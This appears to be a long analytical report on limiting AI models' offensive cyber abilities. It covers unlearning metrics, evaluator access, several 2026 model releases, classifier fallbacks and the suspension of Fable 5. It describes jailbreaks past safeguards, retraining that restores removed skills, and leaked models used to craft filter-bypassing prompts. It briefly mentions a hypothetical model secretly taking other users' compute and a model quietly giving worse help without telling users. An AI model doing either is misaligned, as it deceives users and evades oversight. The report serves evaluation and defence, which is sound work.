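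This is a much better basis for a release decision than a refusal rate, because it tests the model an attacker could make. But OpenAI didn't retrain the other open-weight models, so it underestimated what attackers could already do with them. It may also have underestimated what they could do with gpt-oss, since it used fairly simple tools and didn't put back the biology texts it had filtered out before training. The researchers also warn against comparing each release only with earlier ones, because small increases in capability could add up to a dangerous model.

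### Checking what else changed

A model that has lost all its abilities passes any test of removal, so evaluators also have to measure the damage. Che and colleagues combine the two in an unlearning score:

score = (fall in WMDP accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original WMDP accuracy − 25%)

A perfect method scores 1, and the original model scores 0. MT-Bench counts for half of the general ability measure, and two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and AGIEval, make up the other half. RMU lowered WMDP accuracy by 44 points and general ability by 6, so it scores (44 − 6)/45, or 0.84. TAR lowered WMDP accuracy by 42 points but general ability by 38, so it scores only 0.09.

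Multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's general abilities, as well as dangerous knowledge it still has. After training with TAR, a model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, fell from 64% to 54%, which suggests a weaker but usable model. Its score on MT-Bench, which grades written answers, fell from 7.8 to 1.2. A developer that checked only MMLU would have missed most of the damage.

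The average can't show whether the adjustment damaged related subjects, such as defensive security or ordinary virology, where RMU did the most harm in its developers' own tests. If a model has lost the ability to write exploits, an evaluator should at least check whether it can still find and patch flaws, debug ordinary programs and explain a published vulnerability to an administrator. If those scores fall as far as the exploit score, the developer has weakened the model's programming ability in general instead of removing one skill.

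### What outside evaluators need

A developer has a commercial interest in finding that its adjustment worked, and outsiders may think of attacks that its staff missed. But outsiders can repeat only the tests their access permits. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. The last column of the table applies these levels to a claim that a capability has been removed.

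| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | What an evaluator could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers only | Minimal | Knowledge, whole tasks and the effect of prompting |
| AL2 | Some internals, such as the probabilities of possible answers | Substantial | Also whether the model favours a correct answer that it doesn't give |
| AL3 | All internals, and the ability to fine-tune | Comprehensive | Also whether retraining or tampering restores the ability |

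Evaluators often get only the first kind of model access, which doesn't let them tell whether a capability has been suppressed or erased. Even then, the developer can make the evaluators' work much more useful by turning off its safeguard classifiers and providing a version of the model that doesn't refuse. To check an adjustment, evaluators would also need the original model, which the developer may consider too dangerous to share.

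It helps evaluators to know how the developer removed the ability, because the best attack depends on the method. Feng and colleagues found that relearning tends to take fewer examples when the retraining data has the same format as the data used for unlearning. An outsider who doesn't know whether the developer used scientific papers or multiple-choice questions might retrain the model on the wrong format and conclude that the removal was more durable than it is.

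Retraining a model and testing it on whole tasks also take time. Charnock and colleagues report that the AI Security Institute and Apollo, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The most generous access level in their classification allows more than 20 working days. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it, and Charnock and colleagues intend their levels to fill that gap.

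Developers have some good reasons to be cautious about giving evaluators access. Answer probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, a version without refusals would be useful to a criminal, and arranging the access takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can probably manage these risks with measures such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, and interfaces that let evaluators run tests on the internals without receiving the weights. An interface that also ran fine-tuning on the developer's own machines would let evaluators carry out the most important step in checking a removal, and seems reasonable to ask of a company that claims erasure. A company that claims only that ordinary customers can't get exploits from its model needs to give evaluators less access.

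### A failed attempt is not proof of absence

One working exploit shows that a model can write exploits, at least if nobody supplied the solution, but no number of failed attempts shows that it can't. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that a prompt that brings out the ability may exist without anyone having found it, and the same is true of a set of training data or a better tool. An evaluation that doesn't find the ability therefore shows only that a particular effort to bring it out failed. Its report should state the prompts, tools and number of attempts, the data and steps used in retraining, the cost, and the final score.

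With these details, readers can judge whether a real attacker would do more. For example, O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens. That finding is more useful and easier to defend than a statement that the models "do not know" dangerous biology.

Evaluators also need to look for abilities that earlier tests weren't designed to detect. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-120b on competition puzzles and simulated networks, and its training data contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. Yet with Fort's simple scanner, the same model found the FreeBSD flaw every time. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's results, because finding a flaw in a file is a different task from breaking into a network.

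## What happened when developers released weakened models?

In 2026, Anthropic, Moonshot and Tencent released models whose hacking skills they had tried to limit, or at least had not set out to train. In most cases, the developer left cyber tasks or cyber texts out of the training. None of the three clearly fine-tuned a dangerous ability out of a finished model, though Anthropic may have done something similar with Claude Opus 4.7. The releases are therefore useful evidence about weakened models, but hardly any evidence about whether unlearning works in a commercial product.

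| Model | What the developer changed | Stage | Who tested the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (April) | Tried to reduce cyber skills by undisclosed methods | During training | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | Did not deliberately train the model on cyber tasks | During training | Anthropic and AISI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | Removed cyber texts and practice tasks | Mid-training and reinforcement learning | Moonshot |
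| Hy4 (November) | Kept defensive security material and left out offensive material | During training | Tencent |

### Claude Opus 4.7

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and released Opus 4.7, it said only that it had "experimented with efforts" to selectively reduce the new model's cyber skills. Bathgate describes these as new techniques. They could have included unlearning, data filtering, or training that rewarded ordinary programming more than hacking. Opus 4.7 may therefore be the year's only real case of removing capabilities by fine-tuning, but outsiders can't tell.

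The published scores come from CyberGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can reproduce known software flaws. The blogger jcmunera reports scores of 73.1% for Opus 4.7, 83.1% for Mythos Preview and 66.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and calls the ten-point gap between the two Claude models intentional. The scores alone don't show this, because Mythos Preview is the stronger model in general and would probably have scored higher even if Anthropic had done nothing to weaken Opus 4.7.

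The best available sign that Anthropic's efforts had an effect comes from comparing Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6, the previous model in the series. Anthropic called Opus 4.7 a notable improvement in advanced software engineering. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a commentary on the model's system card, summed up its cyber ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6. Better programmers are usually better at finding and exploiting software flaws too, so if programming improved and cyber skill didn't, something probably held the cyber skill back.

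This evidence is still indirect. By July the best models scored close to the maximum on CyberGym, and Anthropic dropped the test because it could no longer distinguish between them. CyberGym also tests whether a model can reproduce a known flaw, which is an early step in an attack, so the scores are weak evidence of whether Opus 4.7 is worse at writing exploits. To measure what its efforts achieved, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 4.7 with a copy trained the same way but without those efforts.

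### Claude Opus 5

Anthropic made a more modest claim about Opus 5 and published far more evidence. It states in its *System Card* (2026) that it did not deliberately train the model on cybersecurity tasks, and that any cyber skill probably comes from general improvement. This is a weaker measure than filtering, because a model can still learn a great deal about security from ordinary web text without being trained on hacking exercises.

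Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, is a useful comparison for Opus 5 because the two models have similar abilities outside cybersecurity. In Anthropic's tests of AI research, Opus 5 sped up the training of a language model 14-fold and Mythos 5 sped it up 8-fold. Mythos 5 did slightly better at building a compiler, passing 85% of the harder tests against 81% for Opus 5. If cyber skill depended only on general ability, they should have similar cyber skills too.

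Anthropic ran several cyber tests with its safeguards switched off. In OSS-Fuzz, the model gets about 830 entry points into 228 open-source projects, with no hints about where the flaws are. It has to find a flaw and develop it as far as it can, from crashing the program to taking control of it. In the Firefox test, the model starts from crashes that an earlier Claude model found and tries to turn one into an exploit that reads a secret file. ExploitBench, the browser benchmark on which Kimi K3 never completed an exploit, awards up to 16 "flags" for progress. CyScenarioBench, built by the security company Irregular, simulates multi-stage operations.

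The last column below shows how much of the gap between Opus 4.8 (the previous model) and Mythos 5 had closed with Opus 5.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, at least a crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% | 99% |
| Firefox, at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% | 87% |
| ExploitBench, average flags out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 | 87% |
| ExploitBench, full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 | 75% |
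| Firefox, full exploits in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 | 55% |
| CyScenarioBench, average solve rate | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% | 41% |
| OSS-Fuzz, full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 | 31% |

Opus 5 nearly matched Mythos 5 in the early stages but finished much less often. In the Firefox test, Mythos 5 produced a full exploit in 98% of the trials in which it made any progress, compared with 60% for Opus 5 and 13% for Opus 4.8.

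Anthropic concludes that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at exploiting them. Only OSS-Fuzz tests finding, because the Firefox test gives the models the crashes, and partial progress there measures the beginning of an exploit. OSS-Fuzz is weak evidence on exploiting because it compares 4 successes with 13. By the usual formula for two models on shared tasks, that difference of 9 has a margin of error of up to about 8. The Firefox gap of 90 exploits is far more convincing, even though the 250 trials cover only 50 kinds of crash.

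Opus 5 wrote six times as many Firefox exploits as its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and the number of full exploits on ExploitBench rose from 2 to 99. Anthropic attributes this to general improvement, without any deliberate cyber training. If that is right, a developer that leaves cyber tasks out of each new model's training should still expect exploit writing to improve, but more slowly than it would with those tasks.

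### Why does Opus 5 trail Mythos 5?

SecurityWeek's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Nears Mythos 5 on Finding Bugs* reports that Anthropic says it deliberately created the gap between the two models by not training Opus 5 on offensive tasks. The two models perform similarly on AI research, which supports that explanation, since a model that was weaker overall should have trailed there too.

But some of Anthropic's other findings suggest that Mythos 5 is simply the better model on hard problems. In chemistry and biology, Opus 5 did about as well on automated tests, but Anthropic still judged Mythos 5 to be stronger based on additional evidence. Results on ExploitGym, a public benchmark of 869 real flaws, also suggest a general difference in ability. Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 5* that Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when each had two hours per flaw but fell behind when each had six. If Opus 5 only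 lacked training in exploits, it should have fallen behind at two hours too, so it may have more trouble with long tasks of any kind. This reading is tentative, partly because each model also judged whether its own exploits had used the intended flaw.

The gap probably has more than one cause, and the published results aren't enough to determine how much each contributes. That would require comparing two versions of Opus 5, one trained with cyber tasks and one without.

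### Network attacks

AISI found much less difference between the two models in its tests. It gave an early version of Opus 5 three simulated networks to attack, and concluded that the model performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview.

On a simulated company network called The Last Ones, Opus 5 completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts, which AISI considered comparable to the two Mythos models. On Doing Life, a similar network with some basic defences, it reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than the Mythos models. It did not finish Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that only Mythos Preview had completed (in 3 of 10 attempts), but it completed more steps there on average than Mythos 5.

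These results are consistent with Anthropic's. The simulated networks contain outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, because real networks often do. An attacker who finds a reused password has little need to exploit a memory error in a browser. Leaving out cyber tasks may therefore have protected well-maintained software such as Firefox more than it protected small companies with neglected networks. AISI judges that Opus 5 can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it has access to them, about as well as the Mythos models can. As in the Kimi K3 test, nobody was defending the simulated networks.

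Anthropic gave Opus 5 nearly the same cyber safeguards as Fable 5, its most capable public model at the time, so it evidently didn't consider Opus 5's lack of exploit skill enough protection.

### A weaker model for one request at a time

Fable 5 is a different approach to the same problem. According to SecurityWeek, it has the same underlying model as Mythos 5 but with safeguards for public use. Its weights therefore have all of Mythos 5's capabilities, and classifiers have to keep customers from using the dangerous ones.

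The system screens all traffic with a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity. When the probe flags something, a separate language model reviews the conversation and helps decide whether to block it. Opus 5 uses a slightly relaxed version of the same system. If a request to Opus 5 trips the classifiers in Anthropic's own apps, such as Claude.ai and Claude Code, the weaker Opus 4.8 answers that request, and Opus 5 still answers the others.

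How much protection this gives depends on what the classifiers miss. If they catch a share r of requests for exploits, the main model succeeds at a rate s and the fallback model at a rate w, then the overall success rate is

success rate = r · w + (1 − r) · s

For example, a developer could put Mythos 5, which scored 88.4% on Firefox, behind such a system and use Opus 4.8, which scored 8.8%, as the fallback.

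| Requests caught | Overall success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 88.4% |
| 50% | 48.6% |
| 90% | 16.8% |
| 99% | 9.6% |

When the classifiers catch 99% of exploit seekers' requests, those users do barely better than if the developer had served Opus 4.8 to everyone, while all other customers keep the stronger model. Exploit seekers could do worse than this in practice, because the fallback model has its own refusals and filters. A determined attacker could do much better by finding wording that the classifiers miss and using it every time, so the average over all requests is a poor guide to how well such an attacker would do.

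Anthropic therefore paid outsiders to look for such wording. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 100 hours on an early version of Opus 5 and completed one of the test tasks, using prompts specific to that task. 10a Labs spent about 16 hours and completed none, and Gray Swan's automated attacker failed at every task after 150 attempts at each. These results are encouraging, but a criminal group or a government could spend far more than a hundred hours.

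If the classifiers fail, what an attacker can do depends on the model's weights. Someone who gets past the classifiers on Fable 5 reaches a model that wrote Firefox exploits in 88% of trials, compared with 52% for Opus 5. Weakening the model and filtering its requests therefore work well together, and Opus 5 has some of both.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot couldn't use a fallback model in the same way because it planned to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it changed the training instead. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed cyber content and vulnerability-research tasks from the mid-training data and the reinforcement-learning environments, but kept general programming. Mid-training data is a more carefully chosen set of texts that a model is trained on after its first pass through general text.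 Reinforcement-learning environments are simulated tasks that train the model through rewards.

Moonshot then tested a similar version without these measures, which Anthropic had not reported doing with either Opus model. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, the unrestricted version scored 90.5% and K3.1 Pro 81.0%. Because the two versions were otherwise alike, this is the year's best evidence that leaving out cyber material makes a model worse at hacking. Nobody outside Moonshot had verified the figures when The Indian Express reported them.

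The 9.5-point fall in the success rate means that the failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. How much this matters depends on the attack. If an attack needs ten steps in a row, and each succeeds independently at the rate in Moonshot's test, the unrestricted version would complete it 37% of the time (0.905¹⁰) and K3.1 Pro 12% of the time (0.81¹⁰). But if the attacker needs only one success and can try a task twice, the figures are 99% and 96%, so the measures make almost no difference. Neither calculation is a forecast, because real attacks lie somewhere between these extremes and failures tend to cluster on the hardest tasks.

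Chance could also explain part of the fall. A fall of this size would be about equal to its margin of error if each test had 100 unrelated tasks, and twice the margin if each had 400.

The test also gives a single score for finding flaws and exploiting them, so it doesn't show whether K3.1 Pro lost mainly its ability to write exploits, as Moonshot presumably hoped, or mainly its ability to find flaws, which would hurt defenders more. Separate scores like those for Opus 5 would distinguish the two.

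Despite the measures, K3.1 Pro beat its predecessor, Kimi K3, on the same test. General improvement more than made up for the missing material, much as it did for Opus 5. Moonshot says it aims to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". In July, The Decoder described Kimi K3 as setting a new benchmark among open-weight models for offensive cyber work. A stronger successor could meet Moonshot's aim by staying behind the best closed models and still be the most capable hacking model attackers had ever been able to download. For someone deciding whether the release is safe, the comparison with other open-weight models matters more than the comparison with closed ones.

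### Could someone train the cyber skills back in?

The data-filtering experiments with language models gave encouraging results on durability, but they filtered the text from the start of training. Moonshot's measures seem to have begun later. The general training text contains security blogs, textbooks and exploit code, and K3.1 Pro may well have learnt from them before mid-training. *DETER* (2026) cites findings by Rathi and Radford that this kind of suppression is weaker when the developer starts it later. If K3.1 Pro already knows the basics, someone retraining it to restore the dangerous capabilities would have less to teach it.

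The missing material is also fairly easy to find, since security researchers publish exploits and competition puzzles. In biology, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a filtered model that had no measurable disadvantage on tests involving viruses after training on the withheld data. Judging by Moonshot's unrestricted version, an attacker could hope to recover about nine and a half points on its test.

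K3.1 Pro's size may protect it better than its training does. The model has about 3 trillion parameters, so its weights take up roughly 1.5 terabytes even at 4 bits each. Fine-tuning needs considerably more memory than that, and few criminals have the hardware. Practice on hacking puzzles alone may also restore little ability, since it barely improved gpt-oss when OpenAI tried it. Moonshot or an outside group could test this by retraining K3.1 Pro on public exploit code and reporting both the score and the cost.

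### Hy4

When Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November, it said it had limited the model's security training to defensive uses, such as identifying software flaws and helping to fix them. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company excluded material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing them for weaknesses. A shorter Reuters version lists exploit development, reverse engineering and penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) among the excluded subjects.

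Tencent's evidence is the weakest of the four. Its own security staff tested Hy4 and reported nothing to suggest "higher risks" of it helping with break-ins or with getting past security protections. That is hard to interpret without knowing what they compared it with. If they meant the previous Hunyuan model, Hy4 could be just as dangerous as its predecessor. If they meant the best open-weight models, the result is better evidence about Hy4's general ability than about the filtering. Unlike Moonshot, Tencent gave no scores for versions with and without the measures. It promised to publish the weights later, with a report on its safety testing.

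Outsiders may be able to make part of the comparison themselves, because the weights of an earlier version are already public. Tencent's *Hy4 Preview* describes training data that the company built with its own software engineers, game developers, finance analysts and security experts. If Tencent had not yet restricted the security material at that stage, comparing the two versions would show roughly what the restriction did. The comparison would be less precise than Moonshot's, since the final model presumably differs from the preview in other ways. If the preview was trained on the unrestricted material, an attacker who wanted the missing skills could also start from it.

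Other Chinese developers relied less on changing the model. Alibaba announced its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, according to Ding and Anderson, an approach that doesn't depend on any filter working. Z.AI published the weights of GLM-5.3 but first carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems. The warnings give defenders a head start, but they help only with flaws that Z.AI found and the organisations then fixed. Xiaojian Li, who founded the AI safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that leaving offensive material out of training is "a good balance between cost and effectiveness, but it's not perfect".

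### Can a model keep only the defensive skills?

The Opus 5 results are the best evidence that a model can be good at finding flaws but worse at exploiting them. Opus 5 finds nearly as many flaws as Mythos 5 but turns fewer of them into exploits, which makes it more useful for repairing software than for attacking it.

The separation is only partial, though. Opus 5 still wrote a full exploit in over half of the Firefox trials. Finding new flaws also helps attackers, who can then write the exploits by hand or give the list of flaws to another model.

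Anthropic's filter therefore also distinguishes between source code, which programmers write, and compiled binaries, which companies usually distribute. Opus 5 may look for flaws in source code at every level of access, but it may not look for them in binaries. Programmers have the source code of their own products, and an attacker often has only the binary, so the rule should favour defenders.

The rule gives defenders of open-source software no such advantage, because anyone can download the source code. Mowshowitz observes that it favours those who share only their binaries. A company that keeps its code secret can have Opus 5 check it while the filter blocks outsiders, but the volunteers who maintain an open-source library have to run the search before an attacker does. They may still be better off than without the rule, because attackers who can't use Opus 5 can use other models. Fort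 found real flaws in FreeBSD with a very cheap one.

### What defenders lose

Tencent's list of excluded subjects includes many skills that defenders routinely use. Penetration testers break into their clients' systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. Analysts reverse-engineer malicious programs to learn what they do. Even exploit writing has a defensive use, because a company with hundreds of reported flaws needs to know which ones an attacker could actually use. Hy4 may be worse at all of these tasks, though Tencent did not quantify the loss in its announcement.

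After the attack on its servers, Hugging Face relied on open-weight models for this kind of work because closed models had blocked it. If the open-weight models had gone through the filtering that Tencent describes, they might have done the work, but badly.

Filters cause a more visible loss. jcmunera warned security professionals that Opus 4.7 might refuse requests that Opus 4.6 had accepted. Fable 5's filter interrupted legitimate work often enough that Anthropic loosened it. The company expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's, and in its tests they blocked significantly fewer purely defensive programming tasks. They caught nearly as many harmful requests.

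Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program removes blocks for people who look for or verify security flaws, and companies can apply to use the model for penetration testing. Mowshowitz was baffled that Hugging Face had apparently not applied and had tried to respond to the attack with the ordinary commercial version of Claude. His criticism is fair as advice for the next incident, but a company has little time to apply during a break-in, so the programme mostly helps organisations that join in advance.

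Verifying users does not give a model skills it never learnt. An approved penetration tester gets Opus 5 with fewer blocks, but Opus 5 is still less capable than Mythos 5 at writing exploits. It finished 131 Firefox exploits, compared with 221 for Mythos 5. Anthropic can solve this for a few trusted organisations by giving them Mythos 5. Moonshot could similarly serve its unrestricted version to verified customers, but it has announced no such plan.

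Moonshot argues that open-weight models improve security by letting more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. These organisations are unlikely to get access to a model like Mythos 5, and most couldn't afford to retrain a 3-trillion-parameter model. Any loss in K3.1 Pro's ability to find flaws therefore hurts them, and Moonshot's combined score doesn't show how large that loss is.

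## When should a developer adjust a model already in use, and what must follow?

Anthropic, Moonshot and Tencent weakened their models before customers could use them. A developer that discovers a danger after release already has customers who depend on the model, and has to limit the harm while it works on a fix.

### A correction in four stages

O'Brien, Ee and Williams divide the response into four stages: preparation, monitoring, execution, and recovery and follow-up. They adapted these from the way companies handle computer break-ins. China's guidelines for generative AI services use almost the same four stages, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026).

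In the preparation stage, the developer decides what evidence will trigger a response and who can order one. In one example, a company fears that its model could help more people design biological weapons. The trigger is evidence that someone has used the model to design a new dangerous pathogen, or has used similar abilities to design a harmless organism. The company then keeps the model running only for approved safety-critical customers. It moves everyone else to the weaker previous generation as a stopgap until it has closed the loophole or "selectively removed" the capability.

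The developer also has to check the fallback model in advance, because it may have the same problem. In another scenario, a company finds that its model has been secretly taking computing power from other users' requests. It shuts the model down and doesn't switch to an earlier one until it knows whether that one could do the same. Customers who can't tolerate an interruption also need a backup, such as an older model, ordinary software or human operators. O'Brien, Ee and Williams want contracts to allow such corrections and make exceptions to uptime guarantees, so that developers aren't under pressure to bring back a dangerous model early.

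The developer monitors the model for as long as it is in use, because users can find new ways to get more out of the same weights. It re-tests the model regularly, screens requests and answers, and collects reports from outsiders. Anthropic keeps customers' Fable 5 data for 30 days to study bypasses, and admits in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that this hurts it with customers.

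Someone then has to judge how serious a report is. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic proposes scoring a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. The first criterion is the most useful for deciding whether to adjust a model. If a jailbreak only gives attackers what weaker public models can already do, taking the model away from everyone protects very little.

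Execution starts with containment. In the pathogen example, the developer blocks the user's account and moves most customers to the fallback model. The developer then prepares the adjusted model. O'Brien, Ee and Williams say that such a repair may take time and a lot of experimentation to make sure it works and hasn't caused new problems, but they don't estimate how long.

Other evidence gives a rough idea of how long an adjustment takes. Switching to a tested fallback model could take minutes or hours. Unlearning with a method such as RMU needs little computation, while distilling the resulting model needs far more. Filtering the training data means training a new model, which takes months. Re-testing could easily take longer than the fine-tuning itself, since the fullest outside access that Charnock and colleagues describe lasts more than 20 working days. A developer that promises an adjusted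 model within days is probably planning to skip most of the checks.

In the recovery stage, the developer tests the adjusted model, ideally with outside help, and decides whether to restore service. O'Brien, Ee and Williams call for an "extremely high bar" for restoring a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, and for retiring the model if no repair is good enough. If the developer removed a capability by fine-tuning, and customers can fine-tune the model or its weights might leak, the tests should include checking whether retraining brings the capability back. The developer also compensates customers where appropriate and works out why its earlier tests missed the danger.

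### What breaks for customers

A company that has built a product on the original model may find that the fallback fails at tasks the company has promised its customers. O'Brien, Ee and Williams warn that a full shutdown can break applications and drive customers to competitors, and that in some industries it could lead to deaths. The longer a model has been in use, the greater the damage. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days, before many other products depended on them.

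A customer may not notice that a model with the same name has become worse at one subject, whereas a withdrawal is obvious. Anthropic faced an outcry over something similar in June. Its system card said that Fable 5 would detect requests related to developing frontier language models and give less effective help without telling the user. Simon Willison reported on his blog that Anthropic then apologised and made these requests switch visibly to Opus 4.8. Quietly fine-tuning a live model would raise the same objection. It would be better to give the adjusted model a new version number, publish the tests on which it got worse, and let customers try it before withdrawing the old one.

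None of this affects people who have already downloaded a model's weights, because they have no reason to install a weaker version. Ding and Anderson cite the security company CrowdStrike as saying that hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Even if DeepSeek published a safer successor, the hackers could keep using the copy they had.

Attackers can also use one company's leaked model against a second company's model. In another scenario from O'Brien, Ee and Williams, they use the leaked model to write prompts that get past the second company's filters. The second company considers keeping its model available to approved customers, but decides against it because the leaked model could help attackers break into those customers' accounts.

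### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

A prominent correction in 2026 began with a government order. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Amazon researchers then got past Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models. *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (News Anyway, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order, which required an export licence for any foreign person to use either model, even inside the United States.

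Anthropic suspended both models for everyone, although the order didn't require it to cut off Americans, because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality. By the following evening it had shut off all access, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Better preparation might have allowed a narrower response, since a developer that has already verified some of its customers can keep serving them. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so Fable 5's users could switch to a weaker one.

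The government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, 19 days after the suspension began.

| | What had changed when the models returned |
|---|---|
| Underlying model | Nothing reported |
| Classifiers | A new one to detect the reported jailbreak |
| Access to Fable 5 | Available worldwide again |
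| Access to Mythos 5 | Restored at first only for a set of US organisations |

The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reports that Anthropic added the classifier instead of changing the core model. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and passes the request to Opus 4.8, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The 99% figure covers only one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how many other jailbreaks the classifier would catch.

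Anthropic complied with the order but thought it unjustified. It reported that all eight other models it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration exploit. If so, the suspension did little to keep that exploit from attackers. The fix may not have done much either, since it sends the request to Opus 4.8, which was one of the eight. That helps only if Opus 4.8's own safeguards stop the request. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had an obvious interest in the result, although it says it reviewed the evidence with Amazon and the government.

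A better argument for the order is that on 12 June officials couldn't be sure how much else the jailbreak might unlock. That would justify a short suspension while someone found out, but is a weaker reason for one that lasted nearly three weeks, especially as Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the government's concern.

During the suspension, Mowshowitz argued in *AI #173* that no real fix was possible because a model that can write secure code can also find insecure code. He thought Anthropic could either stop blocking such requests or remove much of Fable 5's ability to program. The new classifier suggests he was too pessimistic about blocking one technique, but it also causes more false alarms in ordinary coding, a mild form of the harm he predicted. His argument applies more strongly to fine-tuning, because removing the model's ability to find flaws would have affected every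 programmer who used Fable 5, while the classifier affects only the requests it flags.

Anthropic had another reason not to change the weights. Mythos 5 runs on the same model, and its users need the cyber skills for defensive work. If Anthropic had fine-tuned those skills away, it would have had to maintain two sets of weights and re-test one of them while the service was down.

### How adjustment compares with the alternatives

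The table compares both adjustments with four alternatives for a closed model.

| Measure | Speed | Reversibility | Cost to legitimate users | Does it depend on private weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model for everyone | Immediate if a tested one exists | Easy | Everyone loses some ability | Yes |
| Removal by fine-tuning | A round of training, then re-testing | Easy if the developer keeps the old weights | Loss of the skill and some related ones | Partly: some protection remains, but retraining may undo it |
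| New classifier | Under three weeks for Fable 5 | Easy | Blocked harmless requests | Yes |
| Approved users only | Fast if the developer has already verified them | Easy | Everyone else loses access | Yes |
| Delayed release | Immediate, but only before release | Easy, though the time is lost | Everyone waits | Yes, while the delay lasts |
| Withdrawal | About a day for Fable 5 | Easy if the developer keeps the weights | Everyone loses the model | Yes |

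Speed and reversibility matter most at the start, when the developer knows little about the danger and early reports may exaggerate it. A developer that has only switched models or tightened a classifier can undo the change the same day. This is a reason to start with a fallback model, used for everyone if the danger is severe, or only for suspicious requests if the classifiers are good enough at detecting them.

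Fine-tuning makes sense later and in fewer cases. The ability should be narrow enough to remove without ruining the model, and most customers should have little use for it. Detailed knowledge of how to enhance a pathogen meets these conditions much better than the ability to find software flaws. Removal is also more attractive when the developer doubts its own security, because it is the only measure in the table that leaves any protection in stolen weights. Even then, the developer should keep its classifiers, since they can block requests that bring back a suppressed ability.

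Withdrawing a model is the right choice when no fallback is safe or when the developer can't tell what is causing the danger, but it is a poor response to a narrow jailbreak. Anthropic argued that developers could hardly release new models if governments recalled every model that had a narrow jailbreak. That seems right if, as Anthropic says, every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses.

### Anthropic's delay

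A developer can avoid having to correct a model already in use by delaying its release. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had moved the start of pretraining (the initial training stage) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He added that it had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that detect misuse.

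CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) describes a six-week delay to the release. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* instead describe a six-week delay to pretraining.

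The pause in releases is the closer alternative to adjusting a model. Anthropic had found that its classifiers weren't good enough for more capable models, and waited instead of serving those models with weak filters. Customers could keep using the existing models, so the pause delayed their access to better models but didn't break anything they had already built.

Delaying pretraining can't make a model already in use safer, but it keeps open two options, data filtering and deletable weights, that are available only before pretraining begins. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was working on its pretraining data, but to improve alignment. It was also moving over 100 more employees to safety projects and setting up restricted computing clusters to make its weights harder to steal. Better security would help nearly every measure in the table, because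 they depend on keeping the weights private.

Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check the delay because they never saw the original date and won't see training begin. The blog also points out that Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. The delay was therefore not news, but the blog concedes that the prospectus makes it more credible, because a false statement there has legal consequences. Outside evaluators with employee-like access, whom Anthropic has begun to admit, could presumably confirm the dates.

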